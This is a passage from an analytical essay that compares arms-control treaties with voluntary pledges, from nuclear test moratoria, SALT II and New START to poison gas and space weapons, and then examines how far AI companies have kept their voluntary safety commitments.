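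The ban required much less than the moratorium had, because it allowed underground testing. The superpowers moved their programmes underground and held most of their tests after 1963. It is therefore unfair to credit legal form for the treaty lasting more than 60 years when the pledge lasted 34 months.

France and China, which stayed outside the treaty, are a better comparison. Both kept testing in the atmosphere for years after they could test underground, so that ability does not fully explain why other states stopped. France tested underground in Algeria from 1961, but it moved to atmospheric tests in Polynesia in 1966 and continued them until 1974. China held its first underground test in 1969 and its last atmospheric one in 1980. Parties to the treaty, by contrast, stopped testing in the atmosphere at once, and India, which had joined, held its 1974 test underground.

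This is fairly good evidence that the treaty made a difference compared with no promise, but it can't show that a clear joint pledge by the three original parties would have been less effective. France and China also had particular reasons to keep testing in the atmosphere. France had lost its desert sites when Algeria became independent, and both countries were still developing large hydrogen bombs, which are harder to test underground.

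In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed another treaty, limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. From 1976 both said they would respect the limit, although neither had ratified the treaty. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The disagreement was partly technical, because the rock under the Soviet test site transmits seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada and makes explosions look larger. In 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. By then the limit had apparently held for 14 years without legal force, apart from a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it had lacked a way to settle accusations of cheating.

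### Thirty years of voluntary moratoria

A later Soviet moratorium shows how weak a one-sided pledge can be. Gorbachev stopped all tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to follow. The United States refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The moratoria of the 1990s have lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested on 24 October 1990, and Russia has not tested since. The United States last tested in September 1992, after which Congress imposed a temporary halt by law. Britain stopped in 1991, and France and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996.

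The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first. According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, 35 have done so. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. India and Pakistan carried out nuclear tests in 1998, and North Korea carried out six between 2006 and 2017.

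The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which arguably released the United States from its duty as a signatory. American law no longer prohibits a test either, because the 1992 statute banned tests after September 1996 unless another state tested, and other states soon did. American restraint therefore rests mainly on policy.

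The treaty has produced a working monitoring system even though it is not in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for its entry into force, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that more than 90 percent of the planned 337 facilities are ready. Russia hosts 32 of them and continues to send data. But the organisation can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force, so in late 2026 it could only rehearse one, in Namibia, with about 250 experts.

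In February 2026 American officials accused China of having held a secret nuclear test and muffled the signal by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. Floyd replied that his network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on 22 June 2020, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that. Nobody could determine their cause from the data alone. If the treaty had been in force, other states could have asked for an inspection.

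President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A year later, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026), American scientists set off chemical, not nuclear, explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of decoupled tests. In November 2026, Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* still reported that none of the officially recognised nuclear powers had tested since the mid-1990s.

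Russia says it will keep its moratorium on nuclear testing as long as the United States does. Its ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, called on nuclear states to strictly respect their voluntary moratoria but said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*.

Neither of the two comprehensive moratoria was under a treaty in force, so legal form can't explain why the first collapsed and the second has lasted. The powers' interests have changed. The United States has data from more than a thousand past tests and powerful computers to use them. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, others would follow and gain a chance to catch up. Detection is also far better than in 1958, so each state has less fear that a rival is testing in secret. The signed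 treaty may strengthen the expectation that nobody tests, but the moratoria among the big powers began before it existed.

### SALT II, the treaty that both sides kept without ratifying

The United States and the Soviet Union several times observed numerical limits without a treaty in force. When the first SALT agreement on offensive weapons expired in October 1977, both said they would continue to respect it while they negotiated a successor. They signed SALT II in June 1979, but President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

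Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, yet in office he agreed not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The limits were generous. One capped each side at a combined 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, and for some years the United States could stay below that number without changing its plans.

The limit began to matter in 1985, when a new Trident submarine would have taken the United States over the related ceiling on missiles with multiple warheads. Reagan had the missile tubes of an older submarine dismantled to make room. The sacrifice was modest because that submarine was nearing the end of its service, but he made it to comply with an agreement that he disliked and that the Senate had never approved.

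In May 1986 Reagan ended the US commitment to observe the SALT II limits, citing Soviet violations, which Moscow denied. In November the United States exceeded the treaty's 1,320 limit by equipping another B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. The Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being. No great build-up followed, and Sokov thinks the arrangement helped preserve some stability while the two sides negotiated START, which they signed in 1991.

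Ratification might not have prolonged American restraint, because SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985 and Reagan kept to it for some months beyond that date. The lack of legal force mattered more for reductions. Both governments mostly refrained from building above the limits, but the Soviet Union never dismantled the roughly 250 missile launchers and bombers that a treaty in force would have required it to cut to reach the final overall ceiling.

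### New START before and after its expiry

New START, in force from February 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The number of warheads stayed the same while the legal position and the means of checking compliance changed.

| Period | Legal position | Means of checking | Official count of deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 to March 2020 | Limits binding | Up to 18 inspections a year on each side, data exchange, satellites | US 1,350, Russia 1,444 (February 2018) |
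| March 2020 to February 2023 | Limits binding | Data exchange and satellites, but no inspections | US 1,420, Russia 1,549 (September 2022) |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | Russia suspends the treaty but says it will keep the limits | Mainly satellites and other intelligence | US 1,419 (March 2023), no Russian figure |
| From 5 February 2026 | No treaty | Satellites and other intelligence | No exchanged figures |

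Inspections under New START stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Sokov reports that Russia relied on article 72 of the Vienna Convention, but that article only sets out the consequences of a suspension. Article 57 allows suspension under a treaty's own terms or with the consent of all parties, and New START had no suspension clause. Russia would have needed another ground, such as an American breach.

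When Russia suspended New START, it stopped cooperating with inspections and data exchange but still promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries. Michael Elliott, a former military representative in the New START talks, told Dumbacher (*Nukes Without Limits?*, 2026) that intelligence estimates become less precise without inspections, and that commanders will then probably ask for more weapons.

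The limit seems to have affected Russia more than the United States. In the last exchange of warhead counts, Russia was one below the ceiling and the United States was 130 below, so Russian planners were probably working to the treaty's number. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Suspension therefore did not lead to a large Russian build-up that American intelligence could see, but it left the United States unable to confirm compliance.

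New START allowed a single extension, which Russia and the United States used in 2021. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for one year after it expired if the United States acted "in a similar spirit". Liang (2025), in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, notes that Putin did not demand an agreement or even an American announcement. He did warn against steps that would upset the balance of deterrence, such as preparations to put missile interceptors in space. The offer included no inspections.

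Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea. He later said "if it expires, it expires", and the United States had given no formal answer when the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. That day he called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. His officials wanted it to include China and cover all Russian nuclear weapons. China refused to take part at that stage.

There are conflicting accounts of what happened next. On 5 February the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping to the limits informally for six months. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions. The Arms Control Association reports that on 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said "I know of no such agreement" and added that the matter was still in the president's hands. By August the two countries had no informal arrangement, according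 to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), which quoted a source in the Russian foreign ministry as saying there were no contacts on the subject. Any six-month understanding reached in February would have run out by then.

It is unclear what Russia has promised. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did not exceed them. In August his deputy said that Washington had rejected Putin's initiative, according to TASS's *Russia open to dialogue on stabilizing strategic stability*. In November Russia and its allies said they regretted that the initiative "was not implemented" (Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026)). Neither statement withdrew Lavrov's conditional promise or clearly repeated it.

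### Has either side gone above 1,550?

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told Kommersant in August 2026 that open sources contained no data showing that the United States had exceeded New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, although he saw many signs of preparations to expand. The article gives no estimate for Russia, and no official count has replaced the treaty's data exchange.

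This is weak evidence of restraint, because each side could add warheads without the public noticing. In the podcast discussion *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), Jeffrey Lewis expected American submarines to return to sea with more warheads after their port visits. He also pointed out that the informal limits had no agreed definitions. For example, New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. A government that drops that rule can reach quite a different total for the same forces.

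Practical obstacles may also explain the apparent restraint. By some estimates the United States could deploy 1,900 more warheads, but this would take up to a decade. Its submarines must return to port before crews can reopen the missile tubes closed under New START, and Congress has set aside $62 million for that work. The Pentagon has reason to avoid anything that competes with its late and over-budget programme to replace submarines, missiles and bombers. The Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich, quoted in Kommersant, expects the lack of limits to become a serious problem in the 2030s, when the new American weapons begin to arrive.

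Each side also has little to gain from moving first. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if Washington began to expand its forces. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, doubted that the United States could increase its numbers without Russia and China doing the same. This reciprocity works without a treaty as long as each side can see what the other is doing, which is now harder.

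Vaynman also told Dumbacher that negotiated arms control goes beyond informal understandings because governments then recognise that deviating or cheating matters. New START had a commission in which each side could raise its suspicions. Under the present arrangement, if it can be called one, an American official who suspected that Russia had 1,600 warheads would have no agreed count to cite or procedure for asking. But these advantages had mostly disappeared by 2023, while the treaty was still formally in force.

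### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Putin and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Trump had wanted to make nuclear arms control a central subject. China had long resisted, pointing out that its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

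Only the last of the joint declaration's four points concerns nuclear weapons. In its two sentences, as published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The text does not mention the New START limits, the test moratoria, or any means of checking. It sets no date for the dialogue. According to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026), the three governments published their own versions, which differ mainly in the order of names.

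Reagan used the sentence on nuclear war in 1984, he and Gorbachev put it into a joint statement in Geneva in 1985, and all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022. Real reductions followed the 1985 statement, but they required separate treaties and a change in Soviet policy. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate a whole class of land-based missiles, and cuts in strategic weapons came only with START in 1991. The 2022 statement came seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and a year before it suspended New START.

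The promise of a dialogue that includes China is a small advance on China's earlier refusals, but it falls well short of what Trump wanted, since the leaders announced no negotiations on reducing weapons. Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would force nobody to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Turning the same two sentences into a treaty would hardly change that. The first rules out a war that all three governments say they want to avoid, and the second would let any of them postpone the dialogue indefinitely without breaking its word.

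## Is a treaty without inspections or duties to act worth more than a pledge?

The Shenzhen declaration provides for no inspections and sets no deadlines, and many treaties are no stricter. The lack of verification and the lack of duties to act are separate weaknesses, though critics often treat them as one. A state may be able to break its promise unnoticed if nobody verifies compliance. When a treaty requires no action, a state can comply by doing nothing, so its compliance is weak evidence of how it would behave if tempted to break its promise.

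### What each gap costs

Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation do little to deter a state that can cheat in secret, but pressure from inside the state depends less on foreign inspectors. A ministry's lawyers can find out what its engineers are building, and a domestic court can rule on a laboratory that no foreigner has visited. The ban on biological weapons had some influence on American officials but apparently very little on Soviet ones. An unverified treaty probably constrains open governments more than closed ones, so it is a bad deal for an open government that fears a closed rival.

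Most of these mechanisms still work when a treaty bans something but requires no action, and a state that breaks the ban cannot claim it lacked the means to comply. But such a treaty gives members no early way to tell who is serious. If members must declare their stocks by a certain date, the others soon find out, and a missed deadline is easy to prove. When a treaty requires only what a state already does, the state gives up little by joining, so the treaty doesn't screen out insincere states.

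Duties to act can also slow a state's return to a weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas in war but lets states keep it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection. By July 2023 they had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Congress had ordered the destruction of older American stocks in 1985. The system also failed to catch every violation, and Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Still, a state that has destroyed its stocks and dismantled its factories needs longer to rearm than one that has only promised not to use its weapons.

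Neither duties to act nor inspections require a treaty. The pledges of 1991 included the destruction of nuclear warheads, which the Moscow Treaty of 2002 did not require. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran consisted of unsigned political commitments, yet it gave inspectors unusually wide access, though some of that access rested on Iran's binding duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When Iran exceeded the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States had left it, inspectors promptly confirmed this. Comparing a verified treaty with an unverified pledge is therefore weak evidence about the effect of legal form.

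### When can a ban do without inspectors?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that could arm in secret and a rival that watches it. A deal saves both of them the expense of an arms race or a war. The first state keeps the deal if what it risks losing outweighs what it could gain by cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

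Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the rival can use to reward compliance and withdraw after a breach. G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

If S is 100, G is 600, k is 5 and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the rival has to detect at least 50 percent of failed attempts. If destroying its stocks and closing its factories cuts the state's chance of success to 5 percent, and nothing else changes, the rival needs to detect only about 21 percent. Positive obligations can therefore partly make up for weak verification.

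The model assumes that everyone knows at once when an attempt has succeeded, which is realistic for battleships but not for germ weapons. Where success can also stay hidden, the rival needs better detection than the formula implies. Legal form plays no role in the model, so two parallel pledges with the same terms and monitoring would work as well as a treaty.

Inspections can raise the chance of detecting cheating, in principle to certainty. If inspectors learned nothing except whether the other side was cheating, the two states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states will not reach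 a deal.

Coe and Vaynman think this is what happened with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected him, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed the inspectors even though he had suspended the programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was still hiding something.

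Negotiators can sometimes limit how much inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors roaming its own factories. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one Soviet plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

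States can do without inspections if they can see enough from outside. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count silos. Air sampling and seismometers likewise reveal all but small underground nuclear tests. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty thought it unnecessary to inspect foreign shipyards for battleships, which took years to build and were hard to miss. But spies could not detect a modest excess in tonnage, and Japan exploited this. Monitoring from outside may prevent a large breach but leave plenty of room for small ones.

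In later work with a co-author, Vaynman applied the argument to technologies with both military and civilian uses. Two properties matter most. If a weapon looks like a civilian product, other states need closer inspection to find it. If the technology is used widely across the armed forces and the economy, that inspection exposes more secrets. Battleships were easy to tell from cargo ships, so states could limit them without inspectors. Uranium enrichment looks much the same whether for fuel or bombs, but it takes place at a few isolated sites, which governments can open to inspectors at modest risk.

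Agreements are hardest when a technology is both widespread and hard to identify. Satellites became such a technology in the 1970s, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. American and Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times, partly because the Soviet Union wanted to count the Space Shuttle as one. For such technologies, states may do better to limit how they use the equipment than to ban it. But others then discover a breach only after the harm has begun.

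### Poison gas after 1925

The Geneva Protocol bans the use of gas in war, but it provides for no inspectors and does not require states to destroy their stocks. Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to reply in kind, so for them it was a promise not to use gas first. A large gas attack is hard to hide from its victims, so the lack of inspectors mattered less than it did for germ laboratories.

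Two parties broke the Protocol, and their violations were publicly known at the time. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia from December 1935. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions for the invasion, but they did not cover oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936. Iraq used gas against Iran from 1983. UN experts confirmed chemical attacks in 1984, yet the Security Council imposed no sanctions on Iraq for them during the war. Neither Ethiopia nor Iran could do much to retaliate with gas.

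Detecting a breach is of little use if nobody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is generally reluctant to act on other states' breaches because it wants to protect the arms control process. Washington was also reluctant to act against Iraq, but because it did not want Iran to win the Iran-Iraq War.

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas but did not use them against each other, largely because they feared retaliation. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military planners to consider gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against them, partly because Germany would respond with gas attacks of its own.

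The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975, so its wartime conduct allows a rough comparison between a pledge and a treaty. In June 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt promised that the country would not use gas unless its enemies did first. American officers later proposed using gas against Japanese forces, when Japan had little ability to retaliate, but the government never approved it. The pledge held as well as Britain's treaty obligation did. Japan, which had also signed without ratifying, used gas repeatedly in China but hardly ever against American troops, who could have retaliated.

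The Protocol may have influenced states that had not ratified it. The United States had not, yet Roosevelt said that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed these weapons. The political scientist Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argues that earlier treaties and declarations had set gas apart from other weapons and made leaders hesitate to use it. Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), gives more weight to military cultures, arguing that most armies disliked gas and had not prepared to fight with it. In either case, the breaches in Ethiopia and Iran suggest that the taboo was weak when the victim could not retaliate.

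### Orbit, the seabed and the weather

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. This restraint began as a pledge in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union both said they had no intention of stationing such weapons in space, and the UN General Assembly welcomed their statements. Neither is known to have stationed any there, either in the four years before the treaty or since.

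The United States and the Soviet Union had little reason to put nuclear bombs in orbit, because missiles on the ground were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. American intelligence judged in 1966 that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide such bombs, and the United States accepted the Outer Space Treaty without inspections of satellites. In 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that would enter orbit but release its warhead before completing a full circuit. The United States did not treat this as a breach.

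A different use for nuclear weapons in space may now have created a real temptation. A single explosion could disable satellites in large numbers, including those on which Western armed forces depend. According to David (2026), in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that Russia is developing a satellite to carry such a weapon. German media went further on 23 November 2026, reporting that NATO intelligence services expected a launch before the end of the year. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports "unfounded", and German officials would not confirm them, as described by Cook (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*

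If the reports are accurate, the treaty did not stop Russia from building the weapon, although article IV bans only its deployment. Other governments would struggle to prove a breach after launch, because they cannot see a warhead inside a satellite. Proof might come too late. The American agency warned that there would be virtually no effective countermeasure once the satellite was in orbit, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO intelligence warns Russia may launch nuclear-armed Sputnik-S satellite in December*. Russia could lawfully leave the treaty by giving a year's notice, which would at least warn other governments.

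The treaty does not explicitly ban conventional weapons aboard satellites, as Mint's *Is the orbit next battlefield?* points out. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary acknowledged that the United States operates weapons in orbit, according to The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*. Russia, by contrast, denies that it is developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. This suggests that the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit makes having one there politically more damaging. But a clear joint pledge might have done the same, and nuclear weapons would cause more alarm than jammers even without a treaty.

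The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids states to place nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. Members may observe each other's activities there and can agree on inspections if they remain suspicious. No breach is known, but lack of interest is enough to explain that. Missile submarines can move and hide, so navies had little use for launchers fixed to the seabed. France never joined the treaty and is not known to have put nuclear weapons there either.

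The environmental-modification convention of 1977 deals with a practice that a state had already tried. From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft secretly flew more than 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over Southeast Asia, mainly to turn North Vietnamese supply routes to mud. The Pentagon could not establish how much extra rain fell. In July 1972, after press reports about the programme, the United States renounced the use of climate modification for hostile purposes, so here too the pledge came before the treaty.

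The convention bans hostile use of environmental-modification techniques only if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season. A small rain-making operation might therefore be lawful under the treaty. Members must also prohibit and prevent violations on their territory, but this takes little effort because there is hardly anything to prevent. A breach would be hard to prove because rain also falls naturally. The treaty has probably held because the technique is unreliable and an army can usually achieve more with bombs.

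### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

Space also offers a recent example of a pledge without a treaty. On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile fired from the ground. The US Space Force catalogued at least 1,632 pieces of debris, according to TRT World's *US won't conduct direct ascent anti-satellite missile test*, and the crew of the International Space Station, which included Russians, had to take shelter. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of such missiles.

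The United States gave up very little. Its last test of this kind was in 2008, and the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, said the pledge "solidifies what has been implicit U.S. policy since 2008" (SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022)). The pledge also covers only tests in which a missile launched from Earth destroys a satellite. The United States may still keep the missiles, test them without hitting anything, jam satellites or attack them from other spacecraft.

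The pledge is easy to check because it is narrow. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that the State Department called it "verifiable and attributable by many parties". Radars can track debris from a test for years, and other states can work out where it came from, so an inspector would add little.

Canada was the next country to make the same promise, in May 2022. Secure World Foundation's *Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments* counts 37 states that had made it by October 2023, including every member of the European Union. Of the first seven, only the United States had ever shown that it could destroy a satellite, according to DatacenterDynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti satellite weapons tests*. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the commitment. Russia and China voted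 against the resolution and India abstained. Those three are the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite in a test.

No destructive test of this kind is publicly known to have taken place since Russia's. The pledge explains little of this, because Russia, China and India have also refrained from testing without making it. Such tests were also rare before the pledge, with only four between January 2007 and November 2021. If tests occurred at random at that rate, the chance of a five-year period without one would be about one in four.

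The competition has moved to weapons the pledge does not cover, much as nuclear testing moved underground after 1963. In late October 2026 China tested a weapon it had put into orbit some months earlier. The Straits Times' sources described it as part of a system for striking satellites and said the test left no dangerous debris. When reporters asked President Trump about it, he said the United States was "also testing a lot of things in space" (CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*).

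Russia and China say they want a binding treaty instead. The draft they proposed in 2008 would have banned weapons in space, but it did little to limit the development or deployment of anti-satellite weapons, according to Asia Times' *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests* (2022). Russia's deputy foreign minister again called for a legally binding agreement in September 2026, accusing Western governments of using "spurious arguments" to avoid one (Anews' *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026)). The American pledge is legally weaker, but it covers a kind of test that Russia and China have both carried out. Anyone with good radar can also see whether a state is keeping it.

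A treaty with the same wording would make a breach no easier to detect. It might make resuming tests harder for a future American president, who currently would not have to observe a notice period. It would constrain Russia, China and India only if they joined, and they have already declined to make the pledge, which is a weaker commitment.

### Legal form, visibility and temptation

The table compares these cases with those from the earlier sections. The ratings are rough because temptation is the hardest factor to judge, and the clearest evidence of a strong temptation is often the breach itself. Some cases appear twice because the temptation or the chance of detection differed between states or changed over time. Whether a promise held seems to depend more on the row than on the column.

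| Situation | Treaty | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Breach easy to see, strong temptation | Geneva Protocol: broken against Ethiopia and Iran, kept between Britain and Germany | Nuclear test moratorium of 1958: broken after 34 months. Roosevelt's promise on gas: kept |
| Breach easy to see, weak temptation | 1963 test ban: no proven atmospheric test by a party, with underground tests still allowed. Outer Space Treaty in its early decades: kept. Moscow Treaty, while START inspections lasted: limits met early | American promise on anti-satellite tests: no known breach |
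| Breach hard to see, strong temptation | Biological Weapons Convention: broken by the Soviet Union. Outer Space Treaty in 2026: preparations for a breach alleged, denied by Russia | Russia's part of the 1991 nuclear pledges: compliance disputed |
| Breach hard to see, weak temptation | Biological Weapons Convention: no known American offensive programme. Seabed Treaty and environmental-modification convention: no proven breach | Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons: kept, apart from the CIA's toxin. New START limits after the treaty expired: no known breach so far |

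## What have AI developers promised, and how much have they done?

AI developers have made promises about frontier models to governments and the public, but none of these promises has the force of a treaty. Their record therefore gives some idea of what a pledge achieves alone, but not of what a treaty would add. Most of the leading American companies have signed three sets of promises.

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
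|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | 29 September 2026 |
| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| Main content | Testing, security, public reporting and research | A published safety framework with limits on risk | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the framework | None in the text; dates announced in December 2026 |
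| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody, though companies promise to report publicly | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its board |
| Promise to hold back a model | No | Yes, in extreme cases | No |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

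- test their models by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run a copy
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
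- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Almost all of the eight commitments are duties to act. A company that red-teams a model and gets alarming results has kept its promise on testing, and no commitment requires it to withhold the model from release.

The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. At first they covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company whose new models trailed the leaders would have had little to do. In September 2023 the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

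Donald Trump won the 2024 election within sixteen months of the commitments. The news site FedScoop then asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises to Biden. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed as they were.

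### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company's existing programme of payments for reporting security flaws covers its AI systems. A company scored a point for each indicator it met, judged only by its own public documents up to the end of 2024 and not by leaks or press reports.

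Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, the companies had promised to "protect children" without specifying what that involved.

The average score was 53 percent, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Average scores varied even more widely between commitments.

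| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Many companies had no audio or image models and got the points automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies described what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real authority |
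| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belonged to a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every kind of risk that the commitments name |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens to understand the technology |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
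| Security of model weights | 17% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17 percent for the security of model weights, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. Changing one company's score from zero to full marks would produce a gap of about this size, and Palantir has a zero in the paper's text but full marks in its charts. Weight security has the lowest average under either figure.

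### What a score of zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found insufficient public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted on its commitment. The companies had not promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. They also have good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, because a detailed description could help someone steal them.

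A scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses works only if they know about it, so a company that has published nothing about one probably doesn't have one. The low score for these rewards is therefore better evidence of broken promises than the even lower score for weight security.

High scores can also mislead. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute, but it was unclear whether members shared information about risks there. Meta earned the point on protecting children for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave a company credit for any constructive step, even when its other conduct conflicted with that step.

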